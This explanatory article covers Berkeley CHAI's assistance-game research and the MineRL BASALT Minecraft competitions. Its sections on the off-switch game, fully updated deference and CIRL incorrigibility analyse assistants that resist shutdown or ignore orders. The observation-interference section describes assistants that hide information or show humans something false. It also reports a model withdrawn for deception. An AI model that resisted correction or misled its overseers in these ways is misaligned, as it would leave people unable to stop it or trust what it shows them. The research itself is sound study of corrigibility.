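# Assistance games at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI after 2019: from theory to AssistanceZero

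## Russell's proposal and the assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, use it to study how an AI system could help people who cannot write down exactly what they want. Russell presented the idea to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A 2020 paper then argued for the approach over its main rival. The MineRL BASALT competitions set open-ended tasks in the video game Minecraft, and in 2025 a system called AssistanceZero learned to help people build in the game.

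### The trouble with fixed objectives

Most AI research follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. The objective is often a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes this example from a textbook that Russell co-wrote and gives it alongside the myth of King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for.

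Russell thinks that specifying objectives more carefully will not solve this problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask* (2020), he argues that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what they all are. A fixed objective also gives a capable machine a reason to resist being switched off. Russell's usual example is a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it is off. He predicts, in an article for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, that the standard model will become untenable as AI moves into the real world. He proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective.

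Three principles sum up the design. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate them roughly as follows:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

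Russell calls machines of this kind "provably beneficial". A mathematician can prove that a machine of a certain design leaves a person no worse off, provided that the person behaves as the model assumes and the machine starts from suitable beliefs. The proof cannot show that a real person or machine meets those conditions, so it does not guarantee that an actual product will be beneficial. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell called a related phrase, "provably aligned" with human values, deliberately provocative, because proof and human values seem not to belong together.

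### How the game works

One of the model's two origins is *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which studied hidden-goal problems. In these problems, a person starts with a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and takes turns acting with an assistant. The assistant sees the state of the world and all of the person's actions, but not the goal. Assistants built this way substantially reduced people's effort in two game-like programs and in a tool for finding folders on a computer. A hidden-goal problem is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a step-by-step decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state and must act on beliefs about it. The paper treats the person as part of the environment, with a fixed pattern of behavior for the assistant to predict.

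At Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player with decisions of her own. They named the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and later papers call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of world states, which both players see
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant (the "robot" in the older papers)
- a rule for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions
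- a set of possible reward parameters, θ, which describe what the human wants and which only the human sees
- a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- one shared reward function R(s, h, a; θ), where s is the state, h the human's action and a the assistant's
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

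At every step both players act, observe each other's action and earn the same reward. Both try to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the discounted sum of the rewards. Since the reward depends on θ, the assistant has to begin with the prior and revise it as the human acts. (Finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP.)

In an example from the 2016 paper, a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. The human's taste for paperclips is a number θ from 0 to 1, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. She moves first and can make only two items. The assistant then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But an assistant that saw two staples would conclude that she likes staples a good deal and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she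 makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does best to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, about 0.45 to 0.55. Her teaching and the assistant's learning follow from the shared reward, without anyone programming them in.

The main alternative to assistance games is reward learning, which infers a reward function from human feedback and then uses training or planning to maximize it. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People pick the answer they prefer from each pair a model produces, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

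### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four Berkeley researchers, applied the model to shutdown. The assistant has one possible action and three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch. The human knows what the action is worth to her, while the assistant has only probabilities for that value.

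Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The extra 3 over acting at once is the value of her information. More generally, the paper's first theorem states that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

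But people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability e in either direction, deferring yields 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10, or 7 − 10e. This beats acting at once only if e is below 0.3, which is also the assistant's own chance of being wrong about the action. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, an assistant that favors acting should defer only to someone less likely to err than it is. An assistant that is 99 percent sure gains nothing by deferring to a human who errs 2 percent of the time. At complete certainty, deferring to a flawless human ties with acting at once, and deferring to anyone else is worse, as the paper's corollary states.

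Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a subtler error model, in which the human is less likely to misjudge when more is at stake. In this model, the assistant has more incentive to defer when it is more uncertain and when the human's decision more closely tracks the action's real worth. It has less incentive when its best estimate of that worth is further from zero. They thought this was partly desirable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

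Designers also can't simply make the assistant as uncertain as possible, because in the paper's simulations, uncertainty beyond what the evidence warranted made it less useful. The loss was greater when the assistant had more actions to choose from. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), describes a fine balance between too little uncertainty, which leads the assistant not to accept being switched off, and too much, which makes it too hesitant to be useful. Benavoli and colleagues have since proved the results again for assistants that learn preferences from data. If the human isn't perfectly rational, an assistant stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty, which a standard neural network that outputs a single best guess does not do.

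### When the assistant stops deferring

In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn what the human wants only from her decision whether to switch it off. The game's inventors listed this as a limitation, because an assistant with other sources of information might gain by disabling the switch, learning from those sources and then deciding for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns that gap into the main objection to Russell's approach. The article comes from the circle of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the approach at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It accepts that an uncertain assistant may prefer shutdown to acting on a poor guess, but argues that the assistant would do better to avoid shutdown, study people until there is nothing more to learn, and then act on its conclusions. In the numerical example, an assistant that could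 find out for certain whether the action was good would also earn 7, and human error at the switch could not reduce that payoff. An assistant able to foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Little is lost if the assistant's conclusions are correct. But if its prior assigns zero probability to the truth, or if it makes a wrong assumption about how behavior reveals preferences, more evidence makes it confident and mistaken, and protests do not change its conclusions. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of an assistant convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it may attribute the request to a bias against admitting that your tastes are plain.

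Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error makes an assistant ignore human orders. (A "corrigible" system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is worth 1. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the assistant compute the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The risky action then always scores higher than the safe one, so no order from the human can change the assistant's choice. In 5 percent of games, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50. Averaged over all games, this is a loss of 2.5, more than the 2 she could gain at best.

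Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty assistant ignores it. Hard-coding obedience to the command lets the human secure an average of 0.9, but it doesn't help if the assistant can avoid the situation in which the button works. Carey also tried rewarding the assistant for shutting down. A large reward made even a sound assistant switch itself off. With a reward equal to what the assistant expected to lose, the result depended on whether avoiding the button brought a trivial loss or a trivial gain.

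Carey's faulty assistant does not disprove the off-switch theorem, because the theorem assumes that the assistant has correct beliefs about θ given the evidence, and his assistant does not. Carey's objection is that an off switch is meant for when other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on one small, verified component and not on an entire prior and reward function being free of bugs. Some later theory is closer to his view. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximizing a single reward function cannot satisfy five standard criteria of corrigibility in every environment of a certain class, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first. Benavoli and colleagues likewise give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

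In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Gleave keep the assistant's beliefs sound but relax three other assumptions of the off-switch game.

- **One round.** If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human answers the first proposal with "shut down", the assistant does better to stay on and propose something else. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", restores deference.
- **A rational human.** Long plans are hard to judge, so people will make more mistakes about them, and the assistant will have more reason to overrule them. Short, simple proposals help.
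- **Free feedback.** Simple proposals mean many questions, and each takes up the human's time. The best assistant will therefore sometimes act without asking.

The failures Freedman and Gleave found were fairly mild. Their assistants tended to pause or act cautiously, and were unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human had just rejected. Gleave doubts that strict corrigibility is desirable, since a household robot that asked permission before touching each cushion would be useless. He would settle for one that asks when it is really unsure, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated. He also notes that, to his knowledge, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" never claimed to have solved Carey's case.

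### Russell's reply

Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky, which the blog Astral Codex Ten published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He wrote that an assistant could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had chosen a prior that ruled out everything else. With a broad prior, it would converge gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. He also denied that "keep observing" is an exception to the off-switch argument, because observing is an action like any other. If observing might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the assistant has reason to ask first, and if it is certain to be harmless, no one has reason to object. Finally, he argued that if the prior excludes the truth but includes something 0.1 percent away from it, so that people end up with 99.9 percent of the value they could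 have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

Yudkowsky replied that an assistant stops learning when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, which happens well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be far from human values for any prior that anyone knows how to write. He also argued that although a perfect learning rule would produce a machine that did what people want, it would not make the machine let them correct a mistake in the rule.

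Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about shutdown, because deference based on uncertainty cannot last once evidence removes that uncertainty. How much this matters depends on the prior. Russell's 99.9 percent figure does not settle the question, because it measures the error by its result and so assumes that a small mistake in the prior leads to a small loss. The two men disagree about that assumption, and nobody has yet written down a prior over real people's preferences that could be used to test it.

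Yudkowsky and Russell also disagreed about whether anyone can build such an assistant with modern methods. Yudkowsky held that developers do not know how to give a deep-learning system such a goal. Russell pointed to AlphaZero, the game-playing program, which combines a neural network with old-fashioned tree search.

### Russell in 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) gives a fuller account of the interview, in Ukrainian. According to this account, Russell thinks it is impossible to build a machine that is perfectly aligned with people and knows exactly what they want. He regrets introducing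 the term "alignment" in 2014, and he thinks it is a mistake to see alignment as a one-time process after which the machine can run unattended.

This is all consistent with *Human Compatible*, whose second principle is that the machine starts out not knowing what people want. Russell still blames the standard model and still tells the story of Midas. In October he asked for changes in law more than in design. He criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and called instead for compulsory government certification before any model reaches the market, like the certification passenger aircraft need before they fly.

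## The 2020 argument for assistance over reward learning, and later theory

The off-switch debate concerns whether an uncertain machine will let people stop it. Researchers at CHAI also made a more everyday case for uncertainty, arguing that a machine helps people more if it keeps learning what they want while it works. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at CHAI, and nine co-authors, including Russell, presented this argument in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah told TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, that the group wanted to explain why he preferred the earlier models from Fern's and Hadfield-Menell's teams to other work the field could be doing.

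### One module or two

Shah describes reward learning as two separate modules, one that estimates the reward function and one that acts on the estimate. In assistance, a single policy does both, and learning about θ is valuable only because it improves later actions.

Reward learners and assistants can both be uncertain about the reward. A reward learner's estimate can be a probability distribution over many reward functions, and its acting module can maximize the average reward or guard against the worst case. But that module cannot plan to learn more, because the learning ends before it acts. To gain the benefits Shah describes, a machine must therefore start out uncertain, as Russell's second principle requires, and also take its own future learning into account when it plans.

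Shah separates what a system does from how developers train it. Learning from human feedback covers any training method that uses demonstrations, comparisons or corrections instead of a hand-written reward. Developers could use it to produce a system that behaves like an assistant or one that behaves like a reward learner. The 2020 argument is about how the finished system reasons, so it does not rule out using RLHF to build one.

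### From a game to a POMDP

Solving an assistance game in full means choosing the human's behavior as well as the assistant's. Shah and his co-authors simplified the problem by fixing the human's policy, π(h | s, θ), which gives the probability that a person with reward parameters θ takes action h in state s. Only the assistant then has decisions to make, and the game becomes a POMDP in four steps:

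1. Combine the world state s and the reward parameters θ into one larger state. The assistant sees s but not θ, which never changes.
2. Build the human's behavior into the rule for how the world changes. When the assistant takes action a, the human takes action h with probability π(h | s, θ), and the next world state depends on both actions.
3. Let the assistant observe the world state and the human's action.
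4. Score each step with the shared reward, R(s, h, a; θ).

The solution is the best response to that human policy, meaning the assistant policy that earns the most expected reward alongside it. The assistant keeps a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible θ, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π(h | s, θ)

For example, suppose an assistant assigns a 20 percent probability to Alice wanting to bake a pie. In its model, she takes out the rolling pin 80 percent of the time if she wants pie and 10 percent of the time if she doesn't. When she takes it out, the probability that she wants pie rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or two thirds, without the assistant asking her anything.

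Shah and his co-authors showed that active reward learning, in which the machine chooses its own questions, is equivalent to assistance under two restrictions. The assistance game must be communicative, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines to mean that the human's choice of action does not affect how the world changes. It must also have two phases, with all the questions and answers in the first and all the useful work in the second.

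An assistant in such a game learns nothing during the second phase, so its best option is to maximize the average reward under the beliefs it holds when the questions end, as a reward learner does. Without the restrictions, the assistant can still follow any plan open to the reward learner, and many others. Given the same correct model of the person, the best assistant therefore never does worse than the best reward learner.

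### Pies, paint and Martians

The paper's best-known example shows why the extra plans are useful. An assistant has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so the assistant makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

A reward learner must finish asking questions before it starts baking, so it can't make the crust while it waits for Alice. Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another, and Alice gets home in an hour. The assistant can make the crust, ask Alice which filling she wants when she arrives, and serve the right pie after two hours. A reward learner that waits for Alice takes three hours. One that starts immediately takes two, but it has to guess the filling, and if the three fillings are equally likely,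 it bakes the wrong pie two times in three.

People often suggested that a reward learner could alternate between ten steps of learning and ten of acting. Shah said this does not work because the modules still don't share information, so the acting module treats the current reward estimate as final. The system would make the pie crust and then add its best guess at the filling, unless the schedule happened to switch back to questions in time.

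In Shah's next example, a reward learner newly arrived in a home might ask what time Alice likes dinner, what color she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if aliens invaded from Mars. Each answer reveals something about θ, but a module built only to estimate θ can't determine which answers will matter. An assistant can, because the policy that chooses its questions also plans its actions. It asks about dinner, and would ask where to hide only if an invasion seemed likely.

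An assistant can also learn without asking questions. In Shah's last example, it starts with something almost anyone would want, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Meanwhile it sees the human collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. It can learn and help in the same session if it knows enough about the world and about people's likely goals to act with confidence. A reward learner could learn from the same behavior, but in standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, the machine watches the whole task before acting in a later session.

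These examples make a convincing case against strict reward learning. A developer could repair the pie-baking reward learner by letting its acting module pause to ask questions and plan around Alice's return, but the result would already be a simple assistant. The paper's contribution is to show that all such repairs move reward learning toward assistance.

### Hard computation and wrong models

Shah said openly that the argument is about optimal agents. He and his co-authors asked whether the best solution to a mathematical problem was something people would want, leaving aside how to find it. An optimal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function that Alice might have, and update them all as she acts. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Fern and colleagues had already proved that choosing the best action in a hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete, even when nothing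 in the world happens by chance. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. No one knows a fast general method for such problems, and most theorists think there isn't one.

Early experiments were therefore small, with around ten or fewer possible goals, until *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the approach at a much larger scale. Shah did not plan to work on algorithms. He thought it more useful to argue more generally that AI systems should combine learning and acting.

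Assuming a fixed policy for the human also has a drawback. The POMDP's solution is optimal only for people who behave as its model predicts. Suppose Alice always wants either biscuits or pie, and is equally likely to take out the rolling pin for each. Seeing the rolling pin should then leave the assistant's estimate of the chance of pie at 20 percent. The assistant with the faulty model still raises it to 67 percent and goes to find a pie dish. Reward learners also need a model of the person to interpret her answers, but an assistant uses its model to interpret everything she does, so a faulty model has more opportunities to mislead it.

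### When an assistant hides information

The 2020 definition allows each player to see only part of the world, but Shah and his co-authors did not study the consequences. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever interfere with what she sees. They defined an action as interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give her more information. Two of the paper's four authors, Scott Emmons and Russell, were at CHAI.

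Sometimes the best assistant has to interfere with what the human sees. In one example, the human asks a computer for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package, and installs one. She gets a reward of 1 if that version works with her other software and 0 otherwise. Only the assistant knows which versions work, and all it can do is remove versions from the list. If four are available and only one works, choosing from the full list gives her an average reward of 0.25. If the assistant hides the three that don't work, she gets 1.

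This seems to contradict a classic result in decision theory, that free information never makes a person acting alone worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolved this by looking at the assistant's whole policy. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. They proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this wider sense. Even single acts of interference become unnecessary if the assistant has no private information, or if it can tell the human everything it knows. They expect that, in practice, messages will take up people's time and people and machines will sometimes misunderstand each other.

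In a second, more troubling example, a human chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers are built for ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the weak preference. Later, the assistant must choose between the two types on her behalf. If she picks whichever option looks better, the assistant's best response is to make one of the computers look as if it is built for graphics chips and see which she chooses.

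This is interference even when one considers the whole policy. The assistant asks a question that matters to its later plans, as Shah wanted, but it does so by showing her something false. It would not need to if she and the assistant could exchange messages freely. She could also signal the strong preference through her choice of computer, using a code agreed in advance, but the authors thought it implausible that a real person would.

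Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual reveals which is better and by how much, while a short summary reveals only which is better. Emmons and colleagues used the Boltzmann model of error, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected value, multiplied by a number for how rational the person is. With that number set to 1:

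- **The manual:** she chooses correctly 73 percent of the time when the better setting is worth 1, and 99.9 percent when it is worth 7. Her average is about 3.86.
- **The summary:** the better setting is worth 4 on average, and she chooses it 98.2 percent of the time. Her average is about 3.93.

The assistant therefore withholds the manual. The gain is small and depends on the error model, which the researchers did not test on people. They simulated a shopping game with five products, in which the human and the assistant had different information about the products' value. Hiding products lowered the reward when the assistant had no private information, but became more attractive as the assistant's private information increased. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect making the choice for her.

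Sharing a human's goal can also make an assistant more open about its failures. Earlier work had found that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages, because hiding them earns better ratings. Emmons and colleagues described an assistant that installs software on a machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterward is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does not run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns logging on.

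These results suggest that an assistant with the right goal may still not be transparent, contrary to one natural reading of the 2020 argument. A person who discovers that her assistant has hidden something cannot tell from that alone whether its goals differ from hers. The authors suggest that designers could have systems disclose any interference and let users override it.

### Learning to play well together

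In July 2026 a Berkeley team that included Russell made progress on the computation that Shah had left aside. Their paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), gave the first efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games that come with a proof of how well they perform.

In their game, the human's preference can change from round to round. She sees the current θ and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her policy assigns an action to each θ, while the assistant's assigns a response to each of her actions. The authors compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned over the same rounds. They define assistance regret as:

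α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward actually earned)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how demanding the comparison is. Their algorithms set α to 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, the target is about 5,057, and a pair that earned 4,900 has a regret of about 157.

There are too many pairs of policies to check them all. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are already about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoided this search by treating the assistant's policy as a set of combinations, each pairing a human action with the assistant's one response to it. The human picks the combination that best suits her current preference. Adding a combination helps less when the set already has many, and existing algorithms can use such diminishing returns to reach the 0.63 factor.

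The two players must also coordinate without a central planner. The human's algorithm works out good policies for both players and rarely changes them. The assistant runs a separate learning program for each human action, and these programs adapt when the human changes policy. Over T rounds, the players' regret, meaning their total shortfall against the target, grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If they agree beforehand on a code for announcing policy changes, regret grows only as the square root of T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it.

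No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than 1 − 1/e in every game, unless RP = NP. RP = NP would mean randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most theorists doubt. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which asks for a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. If each assistant response satisfies a certain set of preferences and the human has only a few signals, choosing the best responses is a maximum coverage problem. This is a worst-case limit, and many games may be easier.

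The guarantee holds only if the human runs an optimization algorithm of her own, which is a lot to expect. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, so in practice someone would have to report it. Preferences may change, but not in response to what the players do. If an adversary could choose them after watching the earlier rounds, any algorithm would lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average in some games with three preferences and two signals. Each player also acts only once per round, so the results do not yet cover the pie example, where one preference lasts through many steps and the assistant has to decide what to do before it can ask.

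Some assistance games are much easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identified a class in which the human can reveal her goal with a single action without losing any reward, and gave a fast algorithm that finds the best policies. In the paper's block-building example, if a robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it builds that shape whatever the human does. A robot that expects her to choose informative actions corrects itself after one block. Both authors are at Princeton, although Fernández Fisac was a doctoral student at CHAI until 2018, according to CHAI's profile, *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*.

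## The MineRL BASALT competitions: Minecraft tasks without a reward function

Shah and other CHAI researchers also set up the MineRL BASALT competitions, a practical test of how well machines can learn what people want. The competitions took place in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Teams built agents for four tasks without reward functions in Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and build whatever they like. Seven CHAI members, including Shah, Russell and Anca Dragan, helped launch the first competition, according to CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021). Their partners came from OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Eastern Finland and AIcrowd, a platform for AI competitions.

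BASALT is not an assistance game, because nobody acts alongside the finished agent and it does not need to keep learning what people want. People demonstrate a task or give feedback only during training, so BASALT is closer to reward learning, in which the learning ends before the useful work begins. Entrants could also use any method, including hand-written code that learned nothing from people.

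### Why Shah wanted a new test

Researchers usually tested methods for learning from human feedback on tasks that already had a reward function, which they used to score the finished agent. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argued in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* that such tasks can reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so even an agent driven only by curiosity tends to score well. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot earns reward largely by staying upright, so an agent trained with the same reward for every action still reached about a third of an expert's score. A good score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned anything from people.

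In his Alignment Newsletter, Shah connected the competition to the case against fixed objectives in *Human Compatible*. The competition proposal gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realizing that she then couldn't pay her rent. A good assistant would point this out before buying it, but nobody can list in advance every case in which an assistant should hesitate. Shah and his co-authors hoped that Minecraft agents would eventually work out what large project players were building and help with it. That is much closer to an assistance game, and the AssistanceZero researchers later built a separate Minecraft environment, MBAG, to study this kind of help.

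### Tasks, rules and judges

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprinted the instructions from 2022, which were roughly as follows:

- **FindCave:** find a cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it.
- **MakeWaterfall:** use a bucket of water to make a "beautiful waterfall" in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it. The limit is five minutes.
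- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** within five minutes, build a fenced pen with a gate next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** within 12 minutes, build a house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, again without harming the village, then turn around slowly to show it.

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's "picture" was its view when it ended the game. The agent ended the game by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing Escape in 2022.

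For the 2021 competition, the organizers supplied 40 to 80 human demonstrations of each task. Entrants could use at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback to train for all four tasks, according to the competition page on AIcrowd. They were not allowed to extract hidden information from the game, such as the distance to the nearest tree, because nothing similar is available in the real world. The organizers checked and retrained the leading entries after deleting any file over 30 megabytes that might contain a pretrained model or a large dataset.

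Human judges decided the results, since a program able to recognize a good waterfall could also have served as a reward function. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better one. TrueSkill, a rating system with a similar purpose to chess's Elo ratings, turned thousands of these choices into a rating for each agent on each task. The organizers then converted each rating x into a score:

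(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here μ is the average rating on that task and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. An agent's final score was its average over the four tasks. The denominator was always at least 1 so that tiny differences would not look large when all the agents performed alike. The scores only rank agents against others in the same competition, so a 0.7 in 2021 is not equivalent to a 0.7 in 2022.

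### The 2021 results

The competition drew about 300 registrants and 271 submissions, but only ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about five teams used methods of their own. The others adapted the organizers' behavioral cloning baseline, which learned to predict what a human demonstrator would do next. The baseline agent learned to approach waterfalls but seldom made one, probably because pouring water was a tiny fraction of what the demonstrators did.

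The winning team, KAIROS, scored 0.67. It divided each task into steps and wrote a program to move the agent from one step to the next. An image classifier, trained on about 82,000 hand-labeled pictures, sorted what the agent saw into 12 classes, such as caves, animals and water. The agent walked using a policy cloned from the demonstrations. The team wrote most of the rest by hand, including a rule to throw the snowball whenever the classifier detected a cave with high confidence. KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task; its scores on the other tasks were between −0.23 and 0.15. Its agent also won a prize for the most human-like behavior.

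Obsidian came second with 0.61, using inverse Q-learning. A Q-function estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action, and agents normally learn one from rewards they receive. Inverse Q-learning instead infers a Q-function that explains a set of demonstrations, which gives the agent both a policy and an implied reward function. Obsidian used almost the same method for all four tasks, with no extra labels. It also gave the agent a memory of earlier frames, which helped it stay near its waterfall and end the game there instead of wandering off.

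NotYourRL, in third place with 0.55, tried something close to RLHF. Short of time, the team replaced human judgments with rules that ranked clips of humans above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. A reward model learned to predict these preferences with over 80 percent accuracy, but training the agent with it brought no visible improvement. The team submitted a version trained only by imitation.

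None of the leading teams used live human feedback, so the 2021 results are mainly evidence about imitation and engineering. The organizers did not rank human players that year, but they reported that even the best agents found caves much less often than people do. Agents made little progress on the house task, where every score was between −0.12 and 0.18. The top three were close enough that another round of judging might have changed their order.

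### The 2022 competition

The second competition used a new, more realistic simulator, in which agents saw and acted much as human players do. To craft an item, for example, an agent had to open the inventory and use the mouse. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022) announced $20,000 in prizes and a further $100,000 for especially surprising results. OpenAI supplied hundreds of hours of demonstrations and its Video PreTraining (VPT) models, which had already learned basic Minecraft skills from recordings of people playing.

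This time 63 teams made 504 submissions. The judges also compared the agents with two expert human players, both of them organizers. Milani and colleagues reported these scores:

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Cloning baseline | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
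| Pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

GoUp, the winner, combined learned skills with scripts, as KAIROS had the year before. A VPT model trained further on the cave demonstrations moved the agent around, and image-recognition models found caves, animals and flat ground. Hand-written code controlled most of the agent's other actions, including fixed sequences for building a house's pillars, walls and doors.

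UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its own situation and copied what the human did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps, a little over six seconds. Voggite improved the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions. It also added hand-written rules for what the agent should do after those actions, such as climbing down the mountain after pouring the water.

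All the agents could now get around the Minecraft world, which Milani and colleagues credited to VPT. They differed in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the baseline's trouble with the waterfall, pen and house tasks to its short memory, which kept it from carrying out long plans.

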